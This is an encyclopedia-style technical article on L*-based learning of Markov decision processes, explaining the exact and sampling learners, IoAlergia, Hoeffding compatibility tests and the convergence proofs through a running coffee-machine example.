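# L*-based learning of Markov decision processes (Tappler, Aichernig, Bacci, Eichlseder and Larsen)

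## The task: obtaining a checkable model of a random system from tests

L*-based learning of Markov decision processes is a method for modeling a system whose internals can't be inspected and whose responses are partly random. Martin Tappler, Bernhard Aichernig and Maria Eichlseder of Graz University of Technology developed it with Giovanni Bacci and Kim G. Larsen of Aalborg University. The method sends inputs to the system, records the outputs, and uses the records to build a Markov decision process (MDP), a finite model in which each input leads to a next state at random. It adapts L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning automata by asking questions. As far as the researchers knew, their method was the first L*-based learner for MDPs that needs only test results. In their experiments, it produced more accurate models than IoAlergia, a leading passive learner (one that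 works from a fixed set of recordings), from about the same amount of data.

The work came out in three versions. _L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes_ (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019), presented at the FM 2019 formal methods symposium in Porto, describes the algorithms and reports one experiment, with a robot on a small grid. It leaves out the proofs for lack of space. _L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)_ (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019), a technical report from June 2019, adds the proofs, implementation details and a longer evaluation. The fullest account is the journal article _L*-based learning of Markov decision processes_ (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2021), in Formal Aspects of Computing. It contains the proofs, explains in full how the learner's queries become tests, and covers four systems: two grids with 35 and 72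 states, a slot machine with 109 and a consensus protocol with 272.

The claim to be first is narrow, given the related work that Tappler and colleagues review. Chen and Nielsen described active learning of MDPs in 2012, but their method built on IoAlergia. Feng and coauthors developed an L*-style learner for probabilistic automata in 2011, but it needs exact probabilities, which no finite amount of testing can supply. In 1992, Tzeng adapted L* to Markov chains, which are random but take no inputs.

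### Why a model

Model checking automatically compares a formal model with a stated requirement, so it cannot start without a model. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012), which introduced IoAlergia, notes that accurate models of industrial systems take a lot of time and effort to build. Legacy software and third-party components rarely come with the necessary documentation. A model can instead be learned from a system's behaviour, and this has worked for systems without randomness. *Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) describes a case in which researchers built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking, learned a four-state model of the reader, and found a security flaw in it. The three-state model of the newer version no longer had the flaw.

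Other systems respond differently to the same inputs from one run to the next. Randomised distributed algorithms are designed to behave this way, and a system may also look random because an observer sees only part of its state. For such systems, the useful question is how probable a failure is, and probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities from a model.

An alternative is statistical model checking, which estimates the probability directly from repeated runs without learning a model. Mao and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a learned model. First, when a user can choose the inputs, a run is not well defined until someone fixes a rule for choosing them. Second, a learned model can be reused for further questions without new sampling. Their journal article, *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (2016), compares the two approaches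 experimentally.

### The coffee machine

An MDP in this work consists of finite sets of states Q, inputs I and outputs O, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ and a labelling function L. For each state and input, δ gives a probability distribution over next states. L assigns each state one output, which is all an observer sees of the state. Every state must accept every input, so a tester can apply any input at any time. These MDPs have no rewards, unlike many textbook MDPs, which attach them to states or transitions.

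Tappler and colleagues use a faulty coffee machine with three states and two inputs, coin and button, as their running example:

| Current output | After coin | After button |
|---|---|---|
| init | beep | init |
| beep | beep | coffee (0.9) or init (0.1) |
| coffee | beep | init |

Inserting a coin makes the machine beep. Pressing the button then produces coffee with probability 0.9; otherwise, the machine resets and keeps the money. (The two 2019 versions of the paper use the same machine with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.) A trace records one run from a reset, alternating between outputs and inputs and starting and ending with an output: init, coin, beep, button, coffee.

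The MDP assigns no probabilities to the user's choices, so a scheduler supplies them by mapping the history so far to a distribution over the next input. A simple scheduler inserts a coin when the machine shows init or coffee and presses the button when it beeps. This scheduler depends only on the current state and never randomises. With a scheduler fixed, the system is a Markov chain, and the probability of each path is the product of the probabilities of the scheduler's choices and the transitions along it.

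A model checker works with the extremes over all schedulers. The maximum probability of a property is the best that any scheduler can achieve, the minimum the worst, and a guarantee has to hold for every scheduler because nobody knows how the user will behave. The minimum probability of ever getting coffee is 0, since a user may never insert a coin. For the maximum, count backwards from the deadline. With one input left, a user at beep should press the button and gets coffee with probability 0.9, while a user at init has no chance. With two inputs left, a user at init inserts a coin and has 0.9. A third input adds nothing from init. With four, the user inserts a coin and presses the button, and if the machine resets there is time for a second attempt:

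0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

The probability of getting coffee is 0.999 within six inputs and 1 without a deadline. The same calculation with the 2019 probabilities gives 0.96 within four inputs, so the chance of going without coffee is four times as high. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities or in the states therefore carry through to the answer.

### What "deterministic" rules out

Both IoAlergia and the L*-based method learn deterministic labelled MDPs. An MDP is deterministic in this sense if no input can lead from one state to two different states with the same output. Transitions can still be random, but the current state, the input and the observed output together determine the next state, so the full trace determines which state the system is in.

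The assumption excludes hidden randomness. If a coin sometimes jams the coffee machine's mechanism but the machine beeps either way, a tester observes the same beep for two states that behave differently afterwards. Mao and colleagues tried IoAlergia on a slot machine with this kind of hidden difference. Its middle reel had two bar symbols that looked identical but had opposite effects on the odds of the outer reels. The learned models merged the two symbols. They still approximated the overall chances of winning each prize well, but they were inaccurate for some conditional probabilities. With bars on the first two reels and the third not yet spun, the true maximum probability of a third bar on the next spin was 0.30, while the learned models gave values between 0.03 and 0.07. The L*-based method learns the same class of models, so it could not represent the hidden difference exactly either.

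### Learning by asking: Angluin's setting

Angluin's original problem involves no randomness. A teacher knows a regular language, which is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises, and a learner has to find the automaton. The learner may ask whether a particular string belongs to the language (a membership query) or whether a complete automaton, its hypothesis, is correct (an equivalence query). If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis classifies incorrectly.

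A set of Oxford lecture notes, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, gives an example in which the target language is the set of strings of a's and b's whose number of b's leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The learner's first hypothesis has one state and accepts nothing, and the teacher replies with the counterexample bbb. The second hypothesis has two states and still accepts nothing, and the teacher replies with bbb again. After more membership queries, the learner reaches a hypothesis with four states, which is correct. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so learning a target with m states takes at most m equivalence queries. For an alphabet of k letters and counterexamples of length at most n, the version of L* in the notes needs at most m log n + m²(1 + k) membership queries.

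Testing has to replace the all-knowing teacher when the system is a black box. A membership query becomes a reset followed by a sequence of inputs, and an equivalence query becomes a search for a test on which the system and the hypothesis differ. Tappler and colleagues point out that this search is never complete unless one knows an upper bound on the number of the system's states. Without that bound, a "yes" means only that no test has found a difference so far.

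Randomness also means that a single run can't answer a membership query, since coin and then button can give coffee on one run and a reset on the next. But the distribution of outputs is fixed, so Tappler and colleagues let the learner query that distribution for a given test sequence (a trace plus one more input) and keep the answers in an observation table, as Angluin did. Their practical algorithm estimates the distributions from counts. Two earlier L*-based learners for nondeterministic systems also relied on testing, but they recorded only which outputs can occur, not how often, so they would return the same model for a coffee machine that fails one time in ten as for one that fails nine times in ten.

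### Learning from recordings: IoAlergia

IoAlergia learns from a finished sample of traces, without querying the system. Mao and colleagues derived it from Alergia, a 1994 algorithm for random systems without inputs. In their set-up, a random scheduler chooses the inputs, and the length of each trace does not depend on its contents.

The algorithm first arranges the sample as a prefix tree. The root represents the initial output and every other node represents a distinct beginning of a trace, so traces share nodes until they differ. Each branch has a count of the traces that pass along it. The tree is already a kind of MDP, but it is far too large because every return to a state creates a new node. The algorithm must then find the nodes that represent the same state and merge them.

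The algorithm keeps a set of red nodes, which it has accepted as states of the final model, and a set of blue nodes, the immediate successors of red nodes that still await a decision. At the start only the root is red. The algorithm takes the first blue node in alphabetical order and compares it with the red nodes. If it is compatible with one of them, the algorithm merges the two. Otherwise the blue node turns red and its successors become blue. The algorithm repeats these steps until no blue nodes are left.

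Two nodes are compatible if they pass three checks. They must show the same output. For every input and every possible next output, the observed frequencies must lie close together. And every pair of corresponding successors must pass the same checks, all the way down the tree, because two states can agree on the next output and differ later. "Close together" comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. If an output followed f₁ times in n₁ trials at one node and f₂ times in n₂ trials at the other, the check succeeds when

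|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε))

Here ε is a parameter between 0 and 1 that limits the risk of separating two nodes that belong together. If either node has no trials, the check succeeds automatically.

Suppose the coffee machine's button produced coffee in 90 of 100 trials at the first beep, and in 21 of 25 after a second coin. The frequencies are 0.90 and 0.84. With ε = 0.05 the bound is about 0.41, well above the difference of 0.06, so the nodes correctly pass the test. But frequencies of 0.90 and 0.50 would have passed too. With 10,000 trials at each node, the bound falls to about 0.027. The test therefore needs a lot of data to separate states that differ only in their probabilities. A smaller ε raises the bound and yields a smaller model. Mao and colleagues searched for the ε with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit to the data and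 penalises size.

To merge a blue node into a red one, the algorithm redirects the branch that led to the blue node, then folds the blue node's subtree onto the red node's and adds up the counts. On the coffee machine, with enough data, the init node reached by pressing the button at the start merges with the root, and its branch becomes a loop. The first beep node turns red because its output differs from the root's. The first coffee node also turns red, but only its output separates it from init, since the two states respond identically to both inputs. Every later node merges with one of these three. Finally, the algorithm divides each count by the total for its state and input to get probabilities. Merging the two beep nodes above would give 111 coffees in 125 trials, or 0.888.

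IoAlergia converges to the correct model as the sample grows, and it can do very well on a finite sample. Mao and colleagues ran it on two million symbols recorded from a simulated slot machine with 1,727 states, and the learned model also had 1,727. The outputs made learning easier because each showed the position of all three reels and the number of spins so far, which nearly identifies the state.

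A random scheduler visits some states rarely. Where counts are low, there is too little evidence for the Hoeffding test to distinguish different states, so the learner merges them and produces a model that is too small. A passive learner cannot go back to collect the missing runs. In their conclusion, Mao and colleagues suggested active learning as a refinement. Larsen, one of their coauthors, later worked on the L*-based method, which keeps the Hoeffding test but lets the learner decide where to collect more data.

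## How the two learners work, step by step

Tappler and colleagues describe two algorithms that use the same definition of a state. The exact learner assumes a teacher that can supply every output distribution of the system. The sampling learner is based on the exact one but estimates those distributions by testing, and it is the only one they implemented.

### States as classes of traces

A tester sees only inputs and outputs, so the definition of a state has to refer to those alone. Tappler and colleagues adapt the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result about regular languages that groups strings by what can follow them. They treat the system as a function M from test sequences to output distributions. M is undefined for a test sequence whose trace can never occur. Two traces t₁ and t₂ are equivalent if they end in the same output and

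M(t₁ · v) = M(t₂ · v) for every continuation v.

A continuation contains outputs as well as inputs. For example, the learner uses the continuation "coin, beep, button" to find out what follows the button press once the coin has produced a beep.

Each equivalence class of possible traces is one state of the canonical model, the smallest MDP with the system's behaviour. The coffee machine has three classes: traces that end in init, those that end in beep and those that end in coffee.

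Since there are infinitely many continuations, both learners compare traces on a finite set of them and enlarge the set when it turns out to be too small.

### The exact learner

The exact learner uses two kinds of query. An output distribution query takes a test sequence and returns the exact distribution of the next output. An equivalence query works as in Angluin's setting, except that a counterexample is a test sequence after which the hypothesis and the system have different output distributions.

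The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Short rows are traces that stand for states. Long rows supply the transitions, and each extends a short row by one input and an output that can follow that input. The columns are continuations of these traces, initially the single inputs. Each cell holds the output distribution after the row's trace followed by the column's continuation.

For the coffee machine, the table starts with one short row, init, and two long rows. The long row "init, button, init" has the same cells and the same last output as init, so it leads back to the initial state. The other, "init, coin, beep", matches no short row, so its transition has no state to lead to. A table is closed when every long row matches a short one. The learner closes this table by turning the unmatched long row into a short row and querying its extensions.

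One of those extensions ends in coffee. Its cells are identical to those of init, but its last output is different, so it becomes a short row too. The table is then closed:

| Kind | Trace | After button | After coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | init | init | beep |
| Short | init, coin, beep | coffee 0.9, init 0.1 | beep |
| Short | init, coin, beep, button, coffee | init | beep |
| Long | init, button, init | init | beep |
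| Long | init, coin, beep, button, init | init | beep |
| Long | init, coin, beep, coin, beep | coffee 0.9, init 0.1 | beep |
| Long | init, coin, beep, button, coffee, button, init | init | beep |
| Long | init, coin, beep, button, coffee, coin, beep | coffee 0.9, init 0.1 | beep |

After sixteen output distribution queries have filled the sixteen cells, the learner builds the hypothesis by creating one state for each distinct combination of last output and cell contents among the short rows, which gives three states here. The single-input cells of a short row give the transition probabilities, and the matching long rows show where the transitions lead. From the beep state, the button leads to coffee with probability 0.9 and back to the initial state, which matches "init, coin, beep, button, init", with probability 0.1. The hypothesis is already correct, so the first equivalence query returns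 "yes".

The table must also meet a second requirement, consistency, which the coffee machine example does not test. If two short rows look the same, extending both by the same input and output must give rows that also look the same. Otherwise the hypothesis would need two different successors for one state, input and output, which a deterministic MDP does not allow.

Consider a different machine that grinds beans before it pours. After one coin, the button produces "grind", and a second press produces coffee with probability 0.9. After two or more coins, the second press produces coffee with probability only 0.5. In both cases a failure resets the machine. On single inputs the two beep traces look identical, since the button gives "grind" and a coin gives "beep". The learner's first hypothesis therefore has one beep state, and the teacher replies with a counterexample:

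init, coin, beep, coin, beep, button, grind, button

The learner adds every trace that is a prefix of this sequence as a short row. The table is now inconsistent because the one-coin and two-coin beep traces are short rows with equal cells, but their extensions by "button, grind" differ in the button column. The learner repairs it by adding the column "button, grind, button", in which the two beep rows have coffee probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The next hypothesis has two beep states and two grind states.

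Adding all the prefixes is Angluin's original method. Later learners for deterministic systems search the counterexample for a short ending that exposes the new state, which keeps the table smaller. Tappler and colleagues kept the older method because the newer ones are hard to apply efficiently with sampled data. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)*. The search through a counterexample of length 16 might need data on one particular trace of length 8. If each step has two equally likely outputs, seeing that trace once takes 256 attempts on average, and a statistical comparison needs many observations of it.

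### Counts in place of probabilities

The sampling learner cannot ask for a distribution. Its teacher tests the system, stores all the traces together with their prefixes, and offers four queries:

- A frequency query returns how often each output has followed a given test sequence.
- A complete query returns whether there are enough observations of a test sequence to estimate its output distribution.
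- A refine query runs new tests where data is scarce.
- An equivalence query looks for evidence that the hypothesis is wrong.

The teacher answers the first two queries from the stored traces alone. For the complete query, a test sequence counts as complete once the system has produced a user-set number of outputs in response to it. If an output has never followed a complete test sequence, the teacher assumes that it never will and also treats every continuation of the sequence that begins with that output as complete.

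Cells in the table now hold counts. Muškardin and colleagues give an example from a learning run on the coffee machine. (Their variant of the model has outputs on the transitions, but the cells work the same way.) After one coin, pressing the button gave coffee 147 times and init 16 times. After two coins, it gave coffee 65 times and init 7 times. The relative frequencies of coffee are 0.902 and 0.903, so a test for exact equality would wrongly put the two traces in different states.

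The sampling learner instead uses the Hoeffding test from IoAlergia, with a parameter α in place of ε. Two frequencies, from n₁ and n₂ observations, count as different if their gap exceeds

(1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/α))

Two cells are compatible if the learner finds no difference for any output. Two rows are compatible if they end in the same output and all their cells are compatible. For the cells above, with α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.27 and the gap is about 0.001.

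With α = 0.05 and n observations in each cell, the bound is about 2.72/√n. An observed gap of 0.1 counts as a difference only if each cell has more than about 738 observations. A gap of 0.05 needs more than about 2,951, so halving the gap quadruples the data required. The choice of α matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound by about a fifth.

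Other tests can detect a difference sooner. Muškardin and colleagues give the example of one cell with 147 coffees and 7 resets and another with 65 coffees and 16 resets. The coffee frequencies, 0.95 and 0.80, differ by less than the Hoeffding bound of 0.26, so the cells are compatible under that test. Under Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares whole cells at once, they are different because the statistic of 13.9 exceeds the critical value of 3.84.

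Tappler and colleagues add a second rule that separates cells much more quickly. If both cells are complete and some output has appeared in only one of them, the learner treats them as different, regardless of the Hoeffding bound. This works well when the output is impossible in one of the two states, but it can go wrong when the output is rare and the threshold for completeness is low. For example, the coffee machine has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never failing in 20 button presses at a beep. If another beep trace has shown a failure, the learner then splits one state into two. A high threshold makes such spurious states less likely, but the learner needs more samples before it can separate any states.

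As in IoAlergia, the learner treats missing data as agreement, and here it treats incomplete cells the same way. It therefore never has to wait for data on a new row or column, and it can produce an approximate model at any time.

### Representatives and the chaos state

Compatibility isn't transitive. Suppose three traces end in beep, and pressing the button after them has produced coffee with frequencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in about 500 presses each. With this many presses, the frequencies of compatible traces can differ by at most about 0.12. The first trace is compatible with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 0.2 and are not compatible. Compatibility therefore doesn't sort rows into classes, as equality does for the exact learner.

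Tappler and colleagues use a heuristic to group the short rows into classes. The learner ranks the short rows by how many observations each has for single inputs. It makes the highest-ranked row a representative and assigns to it all the short rows compatible with it. It then repeats this with the remaining rows until none are left. Every row in a class is compatible with the representative, but not necessarily with the other members.

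Small differences in the amount of data can change the outcome. If the 0.8 row in the example has the most observations, it absorbs the other two and the model has one state. If the 0.9 row has the most, it absorbs only the 0.8 row, and the 0.7 row becomes a second representative.

The sampling learner also requires closedness and consistency, but it checks whether rows are compatible instead of equal. Closedness requires every long row to be compatible with a representative. Consistency requires the extensions of compatible short rows to be compatible too, if the tests have produced both. The hypothesis has one state per representative. A transition leads to the highest-ranked representative compatible with the long row, and its probability is the observed frequency in the source representative's own row. IoAlergia, by contrast, pools the counts of all the nodes it merges. From the counts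 in Muškardin and colleagues' table, the sampling learner would estimate the chance of coffee as 147/163, leaving out the 72 presses after a second coin.

If a representative lacks enough data for an input, the learner makes that input lead, with probability 1, to a special state that outputs "chaos" and that no input can leave. Since the real system never produces this output, a reachable chaos state marks a part of the model that still needs testing. Tappler and colleagues took the idea from an earlier L*-based learner for nondeterministic systems.

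### Where the tests go

To answer a refine query, the teacher arranges the incomplete test sequences from the table in a prefix tree. For each test, it resets the system and starts at the root. At every node, it randomly picks an input that leads further down the tree, sends it to the system and follows the branch for the system's output. The test ends at a leaf or when an output leads out of the tree.

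The tree is useful because a tester cannot force a particular trace to occur. If the learner needs data on what happens after a failed coffee, only one in ten button presses at a beep will produce the failure. With a tree of targets, the other nine tests may still fill other incomplete cells. In *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023) use the sampling learner inside a testing tool and compare it with a method that mostly follows the best strategy found so far. They argue that the learner's traces tend to cover a broader range of behaviour because it samples to identify each state's transitions.

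The equivalence query checks for two kinds of error, starting with errors in the structure of the hypothesis. The teacher picks a random state of the hypothesis as a target and computes a scheduler that maximises the probability of reaching it. At each step, the teacher sends either a random input or the scheduler's choice, with a fixed probability for each. When the run reaches the target, or can no longer reach it, the teacher picks a new target. After every step, the test ends with a fixed probability. The scheduler's choices take the test to states that random inputs would rarely reach, and the teacher uses random inputs to explore from there.

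If the system produces an output that the hypothesis does not allow, the test has found a counterexample. The teacher then repeats that test sequence, up to a set number of times, to gather more data on it. This search can reveal missing outputs but not wrong probabilities, so it would never find the mistake in the grinding machine, where the two beep states allow the same outputs.

When the structural tests find nothing, the teacher checks the stored traces against the hypothesis by following the trace of each complete test sequence through it. If the trace is impossible under the hypothesis, the teacher returns the part up to the first impossible step. Otherwise it applies the same test for differences as before, comparing the outputs observed after the test sequence with those observed when the same input follows the representative of the state reached. On the grinding machine, it compares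 the outputs of the final button press after two coins with those after a single coin. An observed gap of 0.4 exceeds the Hoeffding bound with 47 observations on each side.

While the chaos state is reachable, the teacher skips both searches and reports no counterexample. Any path to chaos would be a counterexample, but adding it would only make the table larger. The learner needs more data, which the next refine query collects.

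### The learning loop and when it stops

The sampling learner starts with one short row for the initial output, one column per input and a first refine query. Each round then has five steps:

1. Make the table closed and consistent, and build a hypothesis.
2. Trim the table.
3. Pose an equivalence query, and add all prefixes of any counterexample as short rows.
4. Pose a refine query, and update the counts.
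5. Check whether to stop.

The learner trims the table because table size strongly affects learning performance and sampling errors leave unneeded rows and columns. It removes a short row, along with any short rows that extend it, if the row is compatible with exactly one representative, neither the row nor any of its extensions is a representative, and the stored counts for the row and its extensions agree with the hypothesis. The removed rows do not affect the hypothesis. In the conference version, the learner trims only rows. In the journal version, it also goes through the columns from longest to shortest and drops those it does not need for consistency, except any that are the ending of a longer column that stays. A column can become unnecessary when later data show that the inconsistency it was added to resolve was an accident of sampling.

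The exact learner stops when an equivalence query returns "yes". For the sampling learner, a failed search for counterexamples is weaker evidence, since more data may sharpen the hypothesis enough for the next search to succeed. Tappler and colleagues therefore base the decision on how clearly the rows fall into classes. A row is unambiguous if it is compatible with exactly one representative, and the learner computes

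share of unambiguous rows = unambiguous rows / all short and long rows

It stops once this share reaches a threshold set by the user, the chaos state is unreachable, and a minimum number of rounds has passed. It always stops after a maximum number of rounds.

The share measures how well the rows fit the current set of representatives, which may be too small. In the example with frequencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, if the 0.8 row is the only representative, all three rows are unambiguous and count in favour of stopping, even though the 0.9 and 0.7 rows are already statistically different. If the 0.9 and 0.7 rows are the representatives, the 0.8 row is compatible with both and counts against stopping.

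## What is proved, and under which assumptions

Tappler and colleagues prove that the exact learner always ends with the canonical model, and that a simplified version of the sampling learner converges to that model as the number of tests grows. The version they ran differs from the simplified one in several ways, and no known number of tests guarantees an accurate model for either version.

### Which functions describe an MDP

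The characterisation theorem, which Tappler and colleagues first proved in their 2019 technical report, lists four conditions under which a function M from test sequences to output distributions describes an MDP:

1. All traces fall into finitely many equivalence classes.
2. Before any input, M gives a single output with probability 1.
3. If M has a value for a test sequence, it also has one for every prefix of that sequence.
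4. After any trace, M has a value either for every input or for none.

The first condition, from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, makes the number of states finite. The second fixes the initial output. The third holds because no run can continue from an impossible trace, and the fourth holds because every state accepts every input.

The MDP built from M has one state for each class of possible traces, labelled with the output that ends every trace in the class. From the class of a trace t, the input i leads to the class of t · i · o with probability M(t · i)(o). The construction drops the classes of impossible traces. The coffee machine has three such classes, one of which contains "init, coin, coffee".

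No correct model can be smaller. If a model had fewer states than classes, two traces from different classes would lead to the same state, and the model would respond identically after both, although the system does not. A correct model of the same size has exactly one state per class. Since M then fixes every label and transition, two such models can differ only in the names of their states.

As written, the four conditions are not quite sufficient. If we extend the coffee machine's function with values for traces that begin with "init, coin, coffee", as if the machine had reached its coffee state, the new function meets all four conditions. But no MDP has this function, because coffee never follows the first coin. The theorem also needs the condition that M has values after an output exactly when that output has positive probability. The omission does not affect the learners, because their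 proofs start from a system that is already an MDP.

### Why the exact learner ends at the canonical model

A hypothesis built from a closed and consistent table reproduces every cell of the table. It is the smallest model that does so, and no other model of the same size does. Any two of its states come from short rows whose traces end in different outputs or whose cells differ somewhere, so the two traces must lead to different states in every model that reproduces the table.

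When the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds its prefixes to the table, which then contains the correct answer for it. The next hypothesis fits all the old cells, since the exact learner never deletes any, but it differs from the old hypothesis on the counterexample. The old hypothesis was the only model of its size or smaller that fitted the old cells, so the new one must have more states. It cannot have more states than the canonical model, which fits every table.

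For a system with N states, the learner receives at most N − 1 counterexamples and makes at most N equivalence queries, as in Angluin's setting. When the teacher answers "yes", the hypothesis is correct and as small as possible, so it is the canonical model.

The same counting argument limits the size of the table. Each short row added for closedness and each column added for consistency separates traces that the learner had not yet told apart, which can happen at most N − 1 times. The number of output distribution queries is therefore polynomial in N, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the length of the longest counterexample, although Tappler and colleagues do not state this bound.

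### Why the sampling learner converges

Tappler and colleagues prove convergence with the parameter α of the Hoeffding test set to αₙ = n⁻ʳ, where n is the number of sampled traces and r > 2, so α shrinks as n grows. They assume that the system is a deterministic labelled MDP, so the proof does not cover systems with hidden randomness.

The theorem states that, with probability one, the hypothesis is isomorphic to the canonical model for all but finitely many n. Read literally, this is too strong, because it requires exact transition probabilities, and no count from 101 button presses gives a frequency of exactly 0.9. The proof supports the weaker claim that the states and the transitions between them are eventually right and stay right, while the estimated probabilities approach the true ones.

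The proof begins with the statistical comparisons. Given enough data, a Hoeffding test gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)², which is less than 2α. "Enough" means that twice the Hoeffding bound is smaller than the smallest real difference between two probabilities. The data will eventually suffice, because α enters the bound only through a logarithm and the bound still shrinks to zero. Tappler and colleagues count at most 2·|O|·n different tests, where |O| is the number of outputs. Adding up the error probabilities gives

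P(some test is wrong at sample size n) ≤ 4 · |O| · n · αₙ = 4 · |O| · n¹⁻ʳ

The sum of these bounds over all n is finite when r is above 2, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies. By this lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum is the expected number of events that happen, and a quantity with a finite expectation is finite with probability one. The events need not be independent, which matters here because the tables at sample sizes n and n + 1 share almost all their data.

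The number of tests must not grow too fast. Comparing all pairs among n sequences would take a number of tests proportional to n², and r would then have to exceed 3. A number of tests linear in n is enough, because the learner needs correct comparisons only within a fixed, finite set of traces.

For the coffee machine, which has three outputs, the bounds with r = 3 and with a constant α of 0.05 are:

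| Traces (n) | Bound with α = n⁻³ | Bound with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.000012 | 600 |

With r = 3, the bounds for all sample sizes above 1,000 add up to less than 0.012, so the chance of any false alarm after that point is at most 1.2%. With the constant α, the bound is above 1 from the second trace onwards, so it doesn't limit the probability of an error. The sum of the bounds is then infinite, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma no longer applies.

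Correct comparisons are useful only if the sample contains the necessary traces. These are the traces that reach a state without visiting any state twice, each extended by one more input and output. There are finitely many, and each has a positive probability when inputs are uniformly random and tests stop with a fixed probability after each step, so the tests eventually produce them all. If the chance of stopping is 25%, the coffee machine's trace "init, coin, beep, button, init" appears about once in 53 tests. But if a state is 20 steps away and only one of two inputs leads onwards at each step, its trace appears only about once in 250 million tests at the same chance of stopping.

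Once the comparisons are right and these traces are in the table, the hypothesis has the structure that the exact learner would derive from the same rows and columns. If that structure is still wrong, the hypothesis has fewer states than the canonical model, and a counterexample exists. Its length can be bounded by tracking the pair of states that the system and the hypothesis are in as they run side by side. If the canonical model has N states, there are at most N² such pairs, so a longer run repeats a pair. Removing the part between the repeats leaves a shorter run that ends in the same pair and shows the same difference.

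At least one counterexample therefore has a length of at most N² + 1, which is 10 for the coffee machine and 1,226 for a system with 35 states. Only finitely many test sequences are that short, and random testing repeats each of them until the Hoeffding test detects the difference. Every genuine counterexample adds at least one state, so the structure is correct after finitely many genuine counterexamples. A false counterexample after that does no harm, because its prefixes match rows already in the table.

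The last step of the proof applies the law of large numbers. When the learned structure is correct, the estimate of each transition probability is a frequency from an ever larger sample, so it converges to the true value.

### The version that ran

The learner in the proof is simpler than the one in the journal article's experiments:

| | In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in equivalence tests | uniformly random | random a quarter of the time, otherwise chosen to reach a target state |
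| End of a test | after a random number of steps | the same, or at the first output that the hypothesis rules out |
| Trimming of the table | none | rows and columns |
| Ranking of short rows | alphabetical | by number of observations |
| Completeness threshold | one output | set by the user |
| α | n⁻ʳ, with r above 2 | 0.05 |
| Separating cells when an output appears in only one | no | yes |
| Stopping | never | when enough rows are unambiguous, or after a maximum number of rounds |

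Some of these differences are minor. The argument extends easily to a higher completeness threshold, because random tests that produce something once eventually produce it many times. The directed tests still give every input a positive probability at every step, and their length has no upper limit, so they reach every state. Tappler and colleagues set these conditions for convergence, but they prove it only for uniformly random inputs.

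Alphabetical ranking simplifies the proof by ensuring that every prefix of a representative is also a representative, so no representative visits a state twice. Ranking by number of observations gave more accurate models in practice but would need a more complex proof. The rule about outputs that appear in only one cell must be removed because, with a completeness threshold of one, two observations could be enough to split a state.

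The constant α is a more serious departure, and a better proof could not fix it. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far averages stray in an endless series of trials. It implies that the gap between two cells with the same true distribution will exceed a bound of this kind infinitely often, so a learner with a constant α never stops mistaking such cells for different ones.

For runs of realistic length, this hardly matters. If the true probability of coffee is 0.9 in two cells with equally many observations, the bound for α = 0.05 is about 6.4 standard deviations of the gap. The probability of a false alarm at any given large sample size is then less than one in a billion. It rises to about one in 8,000 in the worst case, when the true probability is 0.5. With the shrinking α, however, detecting a gap of 0.1 at 100,000 traces and r = 3 takes about 7,050 observations per cell,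 compared with 738 for α = 0.05. This may be why Tappler and colleagues saw slightly better results with small constant values.

The theorem also applies only to a learner that runs forever, so even with a shrinking α it would give no error bound for the model returned by a run that stops.

### IoAlergia converges too

Mao and colleagues outline a similar result for IoAlergia in their 2012 paper, and *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* contains the full convergence analysis. They assume that the random scheduler keeps choosing every input and that traces can be arbitrarily long. Under these assumptions, as the sample grows, IoAlergia finds the right structure, up to states that behave identically, and its probabilities approach the true ones. The proof for the L*-based learner assumes similar sampling and takes its shrinking α from Mao and colleagues,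 so convergence is no reason to prefer either method.

In the experiments, IoAlergia's parameter also did not meet the r > 2 condition. Tappler and colleagues set it to 10,000/N, where N is the combined length of all traces, so it shrinks only at the rate for r = 1.

Mao and colleagues also show that when model checking a property in linear temporal logic (LTL), the maximum and minimum probabilities computed on the learned model converge to the true ones. LTL properties describe single runs, for example "the machine eventually produces coffee". The result holds because the model's structure and transition probabilities converge, so it also applies to the simplified L*-based learner.

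The result does not carry over to PCTL, a logic whose formulas can contain probability thresholds. For example, the coffee machine satisfies the property that pressing the button at a beep produces coffee with probability at least 0.9. Any learned model that estimates this probability at slightly below 0.9 violates the property, and more data may not settle the answer.

### What a PAC guarantee would add

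A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee would give a tester a sample size at which the learned model is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, where the tester chooses the error ε and the failure probability δ. The sample size can also depend on the system. For example, *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses functions of 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and parameters such as the number of states.

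Such a guarantee is easy to obtain for a single transition in a known structure. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 button presses at a beep are enough to estimate the probability of coffee to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

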